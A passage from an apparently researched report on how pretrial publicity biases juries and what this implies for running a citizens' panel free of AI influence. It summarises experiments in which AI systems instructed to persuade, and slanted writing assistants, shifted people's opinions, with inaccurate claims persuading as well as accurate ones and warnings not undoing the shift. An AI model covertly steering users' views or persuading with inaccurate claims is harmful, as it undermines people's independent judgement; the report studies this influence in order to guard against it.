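where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of twelve. Let d(k) be the chance that a jury starting with k votes for conviction ends up convicting. The share of juries that convict is then the sum of π(k) × d(k) for every k from 0 to 12. Under majority rule with ties split evenly, d(k) is 1 if k is seven or more, ½ if k is six, and 0 if k is five or less.

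In the earlier example, publicity raised each juror's chance of favouring conviction from 42% to 58%, and the share of juries starting with a majority for conviction from about 20% to 61%. In both cases, another 19% of juries start tied. If half of these ties end in conviction, the conviction rates are about 29% and 71%, a difference of about 42 percentage points.

Kerr and colleagues compare majority rule to tossing a weighted coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a single toss will often come up tails, but 1,000 tosses will almost certainly produce more heads than tails. Majority rule similarly makes a slight leaning more decisive, and the effect grows with the size of the group.

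Other decision rules give very different results. The table shows the share of juries that convict under several of these rules, given the same twelve jurors.

| How the jury decides | Each juror 42% likely to favour conviction | Each juror 58% likely to favour conviction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes | 42% | 58% |
| Majority wins, ties split evenly | 29% | 71% |
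| Majority wins, but four in five ties end in acquittal | 23% | 65% |
| Convicts if at least eight favour it, otherwise acquits | 8% | 38% |
| Convicts if at least ten favour it, otherwise acquits | 0.4% | 6% |
| Any disagreement gives each side an even chance | 50% | 50% |

Real criminal juries lean towards acquittal. Kerr and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which evenly split juries were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. In the example, this lean lowers both conviction rates by the same amount, so the bias stays the same, because ties are equally common at 42% and 58%. With a much stronger lean, where a jury convicts only if at least ten members favour conviction from the start, the difference falls to about 6 points, compared with 16 among individual jurors, but only because hardly any jury convicts.

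The effect of a unanimity rule depends on whether jurors change their minds. If none did, only about 0.1% of juries would convict even when each juror had a 58% chance of favoring conviction, and nearly all the others would hang, or fail to reach a verdict. In practice, large majorities usually persuade the rest. If a side with at least eight votes always did so and every other jury hung, 38% of juries would convict and 8% would acquit at 58%. At 42%, 8% would convict and 38% would acquit. In both cases, 54% would hang. The 30-point difference in conviction rates is still about twice the 16-point difference among individual jurors. A hung jury at least allows a retrial before different jurors.

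When the evidence strongly favors one side, deliberation can nearly remove the bias. Kerr and colleagues compare two cases in which publicity adds 10 percentage points to individual support for conviction. In a close case, support rises from 45% to 55%, and with twelve jurors and majority rule, the share of juries that convict rises from about 37% to 63%. In a case with very weak evidence, support rises from 5% to 15%, but the share of juries that convict stays below half a percent. Similarly, when the evidence of guilt is overwhelming, nearly all juries convict with or without the publicity.

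### Testing the model

The model offers a different explanation for an experiment that seemed to support the courts' faith in discussion. In 1978, Kaplan and Miller showed mock jurors a trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Jurors initially thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After they deliberated for ten minutes in groups of twelve, there was no significant difference. Kaplan argued that jurors mostly discuss legitimate evidence, which dilutes their biases.

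Kerr and colleagues point out that the evidence in this experiment was either strong or weak, so majority rule alone could have pushed both groups of jurors towards the same verdict. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) explains that, if so, Kaplan and Miller's conclusion should hold only for relatively extreme cases. Their experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict that the bias will shrink when the evidence is one-sided. A close case would be a better test, because there Kaplan's account still predicts less bias after discussion, while majority rule predicts more.

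Closer cases provide some evidence. In a 1990 experiment by MacCoun, the conviction rate for an unattractive defendant was 12 percentage points higher than for an attractive one among individual jurors, and 18 points higher among four-person juries. Kerr and colleagues also report the initial votes and final verdicts of 94 six-person juries from the publicity experiment by Kramer, Kerr and Carroll, all of which began with some disagreement. Adding up their figures shows that 53% of initial votes were for conviction on juries that had seen highly emotional publicity, compared with 46% on the others. After deliberation, 31% of the first group of juries convicted, compared with 11% of the second, so the difference grew from 7 points among jurors to 20 points among juries.

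Emotional publicity may also have changed how the juries handled disagreement. Among juries that began evenly split, six of the 18 that had seen it convicted, four acquitted and eight hung. Of the 11 that had not seen it, none convicted, two acquitted and nine hung. The publicity may have made jurors less willing to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt, in addition to changing their initial votes. The numbers are small, though, and the pattern just missed statistical significance.

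The model fits Ruva's experiments less well. Juries whose members had all read stories against the wife showed little sign of becoming more biased, although 68% of these readers had favoured conviction before the discussion. One reason is that 29% of these juries hung, compared with 5% of the juries that had read stories against the husband. The model is consistent with Locatelli's finding that deliberation made no significant difference on average, because increases and decreases could cancel out when close and one-sided cases are averaged together. But the finding would also fit if discussion usually had little effect.

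### Agreeing without correcting one another

The model predicts what a jury will decide, but a jury can agree without correcting anyone's memory or interpretation of the evidence. Ruva and Guenther measured these separately. After deliberating, people who had read stories against the wife still wrongly attributed more news claims to the trial than people who had seen no publicity. Deliberation did not change the rate of these source-memory errors. It improved accurate memory of the trial by only about 5%, and only among jurors who had seen no publicity.

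Part of the problem is that jurors seldom challenge claims from the news. *Behind Closed Doors* (Ruva and LeVasseur, 2012) found that jurors discussed publicity despite instructions not to, and rarely corrected anyone who mentioned it. In a later experiment, *From the Shadows into the Light* (Ruva and Guenther, 2015), every jury that had read negative publicity brought it up.

People who haven't seen the news have never heard such a claim before, so they should be well placed to notice it. But they may not trust their memory of a long trial. In the arson example, one juror might say that the business partner testified about the knife. A juror who doesn't remember that testimony could easily assume she missed it.

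Discussion may even create false memories. *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021), which psychologists submitted in the Boston Marathon bomber's case, cites an experiment by Thorley and colleagues. The experiment found that misinformation heard during a simulated deliberation can distort jurors' memory of a trial and bias their verdicts. Source-memory errors did not increase in Ruva and Guenther's study, however, so it is unclear how often discussion adds errors as well as failing to remove them.

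In the 2017 experiment, what jurors had read affected how they interpreted the evidence after the discussion, but whom they had deliberated with made no significant difference. So the unexposed jurors who came to think the wife guiltier did so without any detectable change in how they interpreted the evidence. They may have been persuaded in a way the questions didn't measure, or they may just have gone along with the others. Asking them again a few weeks later might have helped to show which.

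*What Drives a Jury's Deliberation* (Ruva, Diaz Ortega and O'Grady, 2022) examined what jurors said to one another in 63 deliberations with 333 participants. The deliberations probably came from the 2017 experiment, since USF Sarasota-Manatee's *Bias by design* reports that Ruva's team was analysing a random sample of that experiment's recordings. If so, the study helps to explain the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it.

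Juries that had read stories against the wife discussed the trial evidence in a way that favoured the prosecution, while discussion on juries that had read stories against the husband favoured the defence. The same slant appeared on mixed juries of exposed and unexposed members. In the researchers' analysis, this slanted discussion spread the bias from jurors who had read stories against the wife to jurors who had seen no publicity. Corrections of the publicity were no more frequent or effective on mixed juries than on juries whose members had all been exposed.

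Juries whose members had all read stories against the husband also spent less time on the evidence and took informal votes more often than juries that had seen no publicity. They seemed more interested in reaching a verdict than in examining the evidence. If most members already agree, they learn this from an early vote and have little reason to look further.

Bias can therefore spread through ordinary arguments about the evidence. A juror who has read about the knife might never mention it, but argue that the restaurant's losses show how desperate the owner was. The others can't recognise this as outside influence, because the losses were part of the trial evidence. An order not to discuss the news would not prevent this, even if every juror obeyed it.

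### One exposed member in an unexposed group

On the mixed juries in these experiments, about half the members had seen a given kind of publicity. A court or a panel's organisers may worry more about a single exposed member, and the majority model gives a rough idea of that risk. Suppose eleven members of a group each have a 42% chance of favouring a proposal, and outside information has raised the twelfth member's chance to 58%. If they only vote, with ties split evenly, the group's chance of approving the proposal rises from 29% to 32%. If the twelfth member's arguments also raise each of the others' chances to 46%, the group's chance rises to 42%.

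With these invented numbers, one biased vote matters much less than small changes in everyone else's opinion. Most of the danger comes from what the exposed member says before the others have made up their minds.

Other findings suggest that a single exposed member may have little influence. Kerr and colleagues note that groups are less likely to discuss information that only some members have than information they all share. They also find that majorities usually win when a question has no demonstrably correct answer, as with many political and ethical questions. On such questions, the exposed member would need allies to sway the group.

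But one person can persuade the group if the others recognise the answer as correct once they hear it, as happens with simple mathematics problems. Kerr and colleagues stress that the answer only has to meet the group's shared standards, and that these may be wrong. A member whose argument seems obviously right to everyone could therefore change the group's decision alone, even if the argument is unsound. Under a strict unanimity rule, one member can also block a decision without persuading anybody.

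No experiment described here tested one exposed person among eleven others. The two that mixed exposed and unexposed jurors used students in groups of four to six, who watched a short video and judged a criminal charge. Jurors also share a presumption of innocence, which seems to have helped reduce the bias against the babysitter. A panel discussing public policy may have no such shared starting point. It may also meet for several days, which gives members more time either to question a weak argument or to adopt it.

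Removing a member whose outside information has already shaped the discussion does not restore the group's independence. The others may keep the opinions they formed, and they may be unable to tell which ones they would have reached without that member.

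## Where the comparison between publicity and AI exposure holds and fails

Most jury research concerns people who read about one crime and then judged the person accused of it. Members of an AI-free panel may instead have spent years taking in AI-shaped information on many subjects, often without knowing it. The closest match in the jury literature is a small group of studies on general publicity, meaning coverage of a type of crime rather than the case at hand. These studies suggest that general coverage can change how much proof people want, though it may not change their verdicts. Recent experiments show that AI systems can shift opinions considerably when someone sets them up to do so, but nobody appears to have measured the effect of ordinary exposure.

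### Comparing the kinds of exposure

The table compares news about a case, general publicity and AI-shaped information. The entries for AI are partly inference.

| Feature | News about the case | General publicity | AI-shaped information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One crime and one defendant | A type of crime | Almost anything |
| Duration | Usually months, from arrest to trial | Years | Years, and still continuing |
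| Direction | Mostly against the defendant | Either side | Depends on the system and the question |
| Can people recognise the source? | Usually, at the time | Usually, but it may not seem relevant | Often not |
| Are there unexposed people? | Often, in another town | Few | Probably very few |
| Is there a correct answer? | Yes, about what happened | Yes, about what happened | Often not, on policy and values |
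| Does it adapt to the person? | Hardly | Hardly | Chatbots do, articles mostly don't |

A judge can list the damaging stories about a defendant and ask prospective jurors who has read them, but the organisers of a panel on electricity rationing could not list every AI response that might influence its members. One member may have asked a chatbot about heating bills, and another may have read an AI summary about nuclear power. Neither was looking for advice on rationing, but both could have picked up an idea of what a fair price is.

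The direction of AI's influence is also harder to predict. Crime coverage mostly favours the prosecution, whereas an AI system can push people either way. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose personality traits for men and women after seeing descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Descriptions that reinforced gender stereotypes amplified participants' bias, and those that challenged them reversed it.

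A juror who makes a source-memory error once knew that a claim came from the news but has forgotten. Someone who reads an article that a chatbot drafted may never have known that a chatbot was involved, so they could not report the exposure even with a perfect memory.

A change of venue would do little to shield a panel from AI's influence, because people who avoid chatbots still read emails, reports and posts by people who use them. The National Law Review article mentioned earlier reported that only half of Americans had used a chatbot by 2026, so non-users are still easy to find. But *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now draft and refine text with AI.

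Researchers studying AI's influence on a policy question may have neither a right answer nor a fully unexposed group for comparison, which can make it harder to tell whether AI has misled people. Publicity researchers often don't know whether a defendant is guilty, but they can compare people who read damaging stories with people who didn't. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether the faces in a group of 12 looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% where it agreed. The researchers knew which answer was right, so they could tell that the advice was making people less accurate.

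### News about other crimes

Courts have occasionally worried about influences that have nothing to do with the defendant. In 1984, the Seattle Times reported that a court had rescheduled a murder trial so that jurors could not watch a television drama. During the same decade, the psychologist Edith Greene studied general publicity, meaning coverage that is not about the case being tried. For example, if newspapers have just reported that a witness identified the wrong man in a rape case, a juror in an unrelated robbery trial might be slower to believe an eyewitness. Bornstein and colleagues write that publicity effects have held up across many variations, including general publicity, and cite a 1987 article by Greene and Wade.

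Kovera (2002), in *Effects of General Pretrial Publicity on Juror Decisions*, examined how this might work. In the first study, participants watched a news story about rape that favoured either the defence or the prosecution. Those who saw the pro-defence story were more likely to say they would need more evidence to convict a defendant. In the second study, participants watched a story of either kind or one unrelated to rape. Then, in a study presented as unrelated, they reported their attitudes towards rape, watched a rape trial and rated the trial and the witnesses.

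The news affected how important participants thought evidence about the complainant's behaviour was, and it changed the standards they used to judge guilt. These effects depended on the attitudes people already held. However, Ruva and colleagues report that verdicts did not differ significantly between people who had seen stories with opposite slants, so measuring verdicts alone would have shown no clear effect.

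These stories resemble ambient AI exposure more closely than news about a defendant does. They contained no facts about the trial that participants later decided, so a judge could not have told participants which claim to ignore. Similarly, a panel member might have forgotten every AI-written article she has read about energy, but still expect more proof from people who favour nuclear power than from people who oppose it.

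Kovera expected the effect to grow, because jurors probably see many stories about sexual misconduct over the years and small changes could add up to an enormous influence, but her studies did not test this. She also suggested that postponing a trial may work better than questioning jurors or instructing them, since the information should come to mind less easily with time. This suggestion fits poorly with her expectation about growth. A delay of a few months may weaken the memory of one broadcast, but it can't do much about attitudes that formed over years, and stories about other rape cases will keep appearing in the meantime. Her results also suggest that how easily information comes to mind only partly explains the effect.

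Research on real jurors shows how strong a general leaning can be. *Generic Prejudice and the Presumption of Guilt in Sex Abuse Trials* (Vidmar, 1997) examined 25 Canadian trials in which the court questioned 849 prospective jurors under oath. They knew only the charges, yet about 36% said they could not be impartial. Some had been victims of abuse, some feared for children, and others could not set aside a presumption of guilt. Vidmar calls this tendency to prejudge anyone in a class of defendants generic prejudice. Media coverage may contribute to it, but his figures don't measure how much, and they may include people who wanted to avoid serving.

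Generic prejudice also varies with the subject. In two experiments with students, Wiener, Arnot and colleagues found it more often in sexual assault cases than in homicide cases (*Generic prejudice in The law*). The Jury Expert argues that routine crime coverage reinforces stereotypes of Black and Latino defendants and weakens the presumption of innocence for them, however little publicity their own case receives. AI exposure would probably also affect panels more on some questions than on others.

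### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a 100-point scale, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

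The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Randomly chosen members of the public raised it by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. Canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, raised it by 6.9. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

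In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more, on average, than those who had talked to a canvasser.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received about eight hours of coaching. The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI, see how much their own earlier conversations had shifted opinions, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

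The claims did not have to be true to persuade participants, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, and the correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the impression that the partner had lied was only 0.05.

These results suggest that a chatbot's ability to adapt to each person matters less than one might expect. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But the experiments did not compare an AI that adapts to each person with one that gives everyone the same arguments, so tailoring may still help.

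The main limitation in applying these results to a panel is that the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain a heating bill is not using one that was told to argue for a position. Publicity experiments have a similar limitation, because researchers choose stories for their power to bias people. Both kinds of experiment show how much influence one-sided material can have, and ordinary exposure probably has less.

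### Slanted writing assistants

People can also absorb an AI's opinion while they are writing down their own. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts and shifted their answers in a later attitude survey.

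Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, have since run two more experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, while others saw AI suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

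People who wrote with the slanted suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided, a shift of about 12% of the scale's four-point range. This is close to the shift of 13 points out of 100 in the persuasion experiments, although the designs differ too much for a precise comparison. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions.

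Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect than seeing them while writing. Reading a list is more like reading an article than using a tool, so experiments with writing assistants may overstate what people absorb from AI-written text that they only read. But ambient exposure can also include writing suggestions, which now appear in ordinary email and word-processing software, where people can encounter them without deciding to consult an AI.

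*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an opinionated assistant evaluate and elaborate on the AI's ideas instead of searching their memory for their own. Even someone who rejects a suggestion has spent that moment thinking about the AI's argument rather than coming up with one. If this is right, longer suggestions should have more influence, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research that found this. Williams-Ceci acknowledges that her experiments can't settle the question. Participants may instead have adjusted their stated opinions to match what they had just written.

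### How long the influence lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policy positions five to ten months after their conversations, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect after about four and a half months.

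Most of the influence of a single conversation therefore disappears within a year. How much remains after a month is less clear, because the researchers measured the effect only twice. If it shrank by the same proportion each month over ten months, it would halve about every 3.6 months, and more than 80% would remain after one month. Opinion changes may fade faster at first, leaving less after a month. But this result gives organisers little reason to assume that a few weeks without chatbots would be enough.

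The AI systems persuaded mostly with information, so the fading of their effect fits loosely with the jury experiment by Kramer and colleagues, in which a delay reduced the effect of factual publicity but not of emotional publicity. The fading contrasts with the Sean Bell study, in which differences between New Yorkers persisted 14 months after the shooting. But those New Yorkers had kept seeing news about the case, and people who use a chatbot every day may also be repeatedly exposed. Hackenburg and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

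Evidence about other kinds of AI influence covers much shorter periods. The writing-assistant experiments measured only short-term changes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants practised a simulated medical diagnosis with advice from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors, then did the task alone. The study concluded that people carry the AI's errors over into their own work, but an effect seen in the next task may not last a month.

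### Warnings and jury instructions

Williams-Ceci's second experiment tested whether a warning helps. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Suggestions from GPT-4 leaned one way on each topic. The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards.

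Opinions moved towards the AI's position, and neither kind of warning reduced the shift. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced them. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says the researchers told people to be careful both before and after and that "nothing helped". However, participants were spread over four topics and several conditions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warnings.

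This closely matches the research on jury instructions. Telling people about the slant afterwards is like instructing jurors to disregard publicity, and warning people beforehand is like instructing jurors before the evidence. Neither kind of instruction significantly reduced the bias from publicity in the experiments described earlier.

Jury instructions have sometimes succeeded where the warnings about the assistant failed. In Kassin and Sommers's study, jurors ignored evidence when the judge said it lacked credibility. A warning that an assistant is slanted gives people much the same reason to distrust it. The difference may be that the judge identified the evidence to ignore, while the warned participants had to work out which of their thoughts came from the assistant. Some had also written its arguments into their essays before they heard about the slant. The researchers wonder whether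 a warning would work better next to each suggestion.

Labels may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Organisers who label a panel's AI-written briefing papers shouldn't expect the label to cancel the papers' influence.

### Why publicity research may understate the problem

These differences arguably make AI a bigger problem for panels than publicity is for juries. Damaging news about a defendant concerns one decision and usually has a recognisable source. Information shaped by AI can affect a person's views on many parts of a policy question at once, and may also affect their standards of proof, as general publicity did in Kovera's studies.

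Screening would also work less well for AI exposure than for publicity. More than a third of Vidmar's prospective jurors knew they had a prejudice and admitted it, so the court could excuse them. Most people in the writing-assistant experiment sincerely denied that the assistant had influenced them, so asking deliberators about AI influence would miss people like them.

If almost everyone has some exposure to AI, even a careful experiment will underestimate its total effect. Suppose full exposure would move opinion by 10 points compared with no exposure, and the effect is proportional to the amount of exposure. If ordinary people have 80% of full exposure and shielded people still have 60%, the two groups would differ by only 2 points. Publicity researchers rarely face this problem, because they can invent a case or use one that participants have never heard of.

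### Why publicity research may overstate it

The opposite conclusion also has good support. Journalists covering a murder write about the question the jury will decide, and most of what they write favours one side. Most AI output is unrelated to any given panel's question. When it is related, different systems may give different answers, and the same system may help one user argue for a policy and another argue against it.

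Much of the information AI provides is accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some AI models' claims were more accurate on average than those of the human persuaders, though other models were far less accurate. They also cite a 2026 paper by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that talking to an AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. A court has reason to exclude a true but inadmissible fact about a defendant, whereas a policy panel usually has no reason to want its members less informed. But accurate information from an AI can still make the panel a poorer comparison group if it leads members to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached.

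Persuasion on the scale of these experiments may also be uncommon in ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a 14-minute conversation about a political issue is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that how often people encounter a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Bruschke argues that even the effect of publicity on juries may be weaker than experiments suggest.

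The right view probably depends on the kind of exposure. If a member has spent weeks drafting arguments about the panel's topic with a slanted assistant, the writing experiments are a better guide than anything in the jury literature, and they suggest that the member's views will shift substantially and that a warning won't undo the shift. The effect on any one question is probably small for a member who has only read scattered AI-written articles about other subjects.

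Small effects could still matter if they all point the same way. Suppose each of a panel's 50 members has a 50% chance of favouring a proposal, so a majority is equally likely to support or oppose it. If AI raises every member's chance to 52%, the chance of a majority in favour rises to about 61%, with ties split evenly between the two sides. If AI raises the chance for half the members and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the chance of a majority in favour stays at about 50%. People who rely on the same few assistants could easily shift in the same direction, and Williams-Ceci notes that other studies have found political bias in AI-generated text. Organisers might therefore learn more by checking whether popular assistants lean the same way on their question than by measuring how persuasive any single answer is.

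## What the record implies for the design of an AI-free panel

Organisers can no longer assemble a representative panel that AI has never influenced, but they can keep AI out of the deliberation and measure much of the remaining exposure. No published study appears to have tested a panel run this way, so the recommendations are inferences from the jury research unless a named source makes them.

### How citizens' assemblies handle outside influence

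Organisers of citizens' assemblies seem to worry more about lobbyists and journalists than about what members read at home. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality planned to meet in a hotel over five weekends in 2020. Under its *Key Principles, Rules and Procedures*, members agreed not to use mobile devices during sessions, and not to give interviews or post about a topic while the assembly was considering it. Anyone who contacted a member to influence their views would lose the right to take part. The rules did not limit what members could look up between weekends, and the organisers sent all papers by email, so most members needed a device at home.

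Jersey's parliament, the States Assembly, had a similar rule for a citizens' assembly on climate change. Observers who approached a member could not attend further meetings.

newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens’ Jury?* compares such bodies to the jury in a murder trial, whose verdict the public trusts partly because the jurors were free from outside influence. Yet assemblies isolate their members far less than a sequestered jury. They do use hotels, but for a different reason. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, advises organisers to house members of national assemblies together so that they get to know and trust one another over shared meals and evening activities. Time at home is part of the design too. Involve's *Standards for citizens' assemblies*, from a British organisation, require at least 40 members, at least 30 hours and several meetings with time between them for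 reflection. An AI-free panel would get much of its outside exposure during that time.

Assemblies also increasingly use AI. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers are trying it for transcription, translation, summaries and learning materials, and often struggle to explain to members how and why they use it. DemocracyNext expects all its future staff to have AI skills and use AI (*AI Policy*, 2026). AI could therefore shape the notes, translations and summaries that members rely on even if no member uses a chatbot, so the staff of an AI-free panel would need stricter rules than they are used to.

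### Influence from before selection

Courts deal with pretrial publicity by questioning jurors, moving the trial or delaying it. None of these would remove much AI influence. People often can't tell whether something has biased them, there is no obvious town unexposed to AI to recruit from, and a few weeks' delay would probably leave most of the influence in place.

Questions are still useful if organisers use them to measure exposure rather than to exclude people. Organisers could ask which assistants each member used last month, on how many days, and whether any conversations were about the panel's topic. Members could check their chat histories instead of guessing. Asking whether they feel impartial would add little.

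The organisers could then pair people with similar habits and randomly assign one member of each pair to the AI-free panel and the other to the AI-assisted panel. Pairing matters because small panels can differ by chance. If half the population uses chatbots heavily, two randomly chosen panels of 48 have about a one-in-three chance of differing by at least 10 percentage points in their share of heavy users.

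Members should also record their opinions before they receive any briefing papers or learn which panel they will join. Research published by the Scottish Government on Scotland's first national citizens' assembly used member surveys to study whether members' knowledge increased and their opinions changed. Organisers could add questions about AI use to an existing form, such as DemocracyNext's *1.3 Sample Assembly Member questionnaire for Evaluation*. Asking early probably won't make people cling to their first answer, since Locatelli found no such effect among mock jurors.

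Early answers also make small differences easier to detect. If members' opinions before and after the panel correlate at r = 0.7, the early answers account for about half of the variation in the final ones (0.7² = 0.49). Researchers then need only about half as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

This procedure shows only the effect AI has during the deliberation, because members of both panels arrive with whatever influence AI has already had on their views.

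### Influence during the panel's service

Courts tell jurors not to do research, sometimes take their phones and occasionally sequester them. Under a ban alone, jurors still do a good deal of research that judges never discover. In standard cases, 5% of English jurors admitted breaking the ban. If each of 48 panel members independently had the same chance of breaking a ban on AI, there would be a 91% chance that at least one did. The true risk is probably higher, because people have more everyday reasons to use a chatbot than jurors have to search for a defendant.

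Organisers could reduce members' temptation to look things up by answering their questions quickly, since many jurors who do their own research seem to want only to understand their task. A panel could have a research desk where a person answers questions within a few hours without using AI, names the sources used, and keeps a record of each answer.

Members who go home at night could keep a short diary of what they read, search for and discuss about the topic. The organisers should promise not to punish anyone for an honest entry, since a juror who fears punishment has good reason to hide a search. Researchers could repeat the searches to see whether they produce AI summaries. The diary would still miss articles that members didn't know were relevant or AI-written.

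Collecting members' phones during sessions would fit existing practice, since the Irish members had agreed not to use theirs. For the evenings, organisers could lend members phones that only make calls and send texts. This would interfere with family life much less than having a guard listen to the calls. However, a member's husband could still ask a chatbot about the topic and pass on its answer.

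The choice of supervisors also matters. The Seattle Times' *Long Isolation Ahead For Simpson Jurors As Sequestration Nears* (1995) reported the conventional wisdom that isolated jurors sympathise with their guards. This is more courtroom folklore than evidence, but a panel can easily protect against the risk. For example, a company that sells AI tools for deliberation should not supervise a panel meant to show how well people deliberate without them.

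### Influence through official materials

The standard remedies for pretrial publicity don't cover what a court itself presents to jurors. Courts control that material through rules of evidence and public cross-examination by opposing lawyers. A panel usually has no opposing lawyers, so a slanted briefing paper could easily go unchallenged.

Organisers have good reason to be tempted to use AI for briefing materials. *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes research that tested ChatGPT for this purpose by interviewing it and assessing its answers. The article describes language models as strong at summarising but suggests that they may need to work with a human partner. Accuracy is not enough for an AI-free panel, though, because even an accurate AI summary could determine which considerations come first.

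Involve's *What does the standard say?* requires assemblies to publish their speaker lists, agendas and briefing materials in full. An AI-free panel could add a record of who wrote each document, whether they used AI to search, summarise, translate or edit, and who checked the result. Experts could provide the same information about their testimony and then answer questions in person without a screen.

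Such a record would mainly help researchers. Labelling a text as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive, so organisers should replace an AI-written paper instead of just disclosing that AI wrote it. Where the facts have not changed, they could use documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which are very unlikely to contain chatbot text. That wouldn't work for a panel on a recent policy.

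newDemocracy begins its citizens' juries by asking members what they need to know and whom they would trust to inform them, then uses the answers to choose speakers. This gives the organisers less control over what members hear, but a speaker whom members trust may still have prepared with a chatbot, so the record would have to cover these speakers too.

Both panels should receive the same papers and hear the same experts. Otherwise, different information could explain any difference in their conclusions. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a system that would suit the assisted panel. Residents of a German town discussed how to encourage democratic participation, and could question a chatbot whose database contained the information the experts had provided. If a second panel met the same experts without the chatbot, comparing the two panels would show what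 the chatbot added. The chatbot might still introduce opinions through the way it words and orders the experts' information.

### Influence through fellow members

When a juror brings in outside information, a judge can tell the others to ignore it, replace the juror or declare a mistrial. The experiments on mixed juries suggest that replacing the juror may come too late, because bias can spread through ordinary arguments about the evidence.

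Unlike a court, a panel can have several groups consider the same question separately. If a member of one group secretly consults a chatbot, the other groups are unaffected. Members should also write down their opinions privately before and after each major discussion, so that researchers can see when a view began to spread.

Several separate groups also give better evidence than one large group. Let ρ be the share of the variation in final opinions that comes from which group people were in. A group of m people then provides about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) people who never met. If ρ is 0.1, a single group of 48 provides about as much information as eight such people, while six groups of eight provide as much as about 28. The gain would be smaller if members' opinions converged more in small groups than in large ones, and it would disappear if all 48 met before recording their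 final opinions.

Organisers could also vary exposure on purpose. They might randomly assign each group to avoid chatbots from a month before the first meeting, from the first day, or only during sessions. If the groups' opinions varied with their exposure, researchers could estimate the effect of AI without finding people who had avoided it completely. In the earlier example, where 60% and 80% of full exposure left opinions 2 points apart, they would estimate the full effect at 10 points. This assumes that the effect is proportional to exposure even below 60%, where there would be no data.

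### A 48-member panel over 20 days

Suppose 48 people deliberate for 20 consecutive days. They could live in a hotel throughout, spend supervised days together and go home at night, or go home under a ban on AI use that the organisers trust them to obey.

The Simpson trial provides a rough price for supervision. Time.Graphics gives a figure of nearly $2 million, or about $7,500 a day over 265 days, which is probably too low. Money Digest's *How Much Did The OJ Simpson Trial Cost Taxpayers?* gives the county auditor's final figure for the jury as $3,041,161, or about $11,500 a day. Two earlier Los Angeles Times articles are closer to the higher rate. *Climbing Costs* gives $1.1 million by the end of April, about $10,000 a day, and *County’s Costs in Simpson Trial Reach $7.1 Million, Official Says* gives $2.1 million by the end of July, about $10,400 a day.

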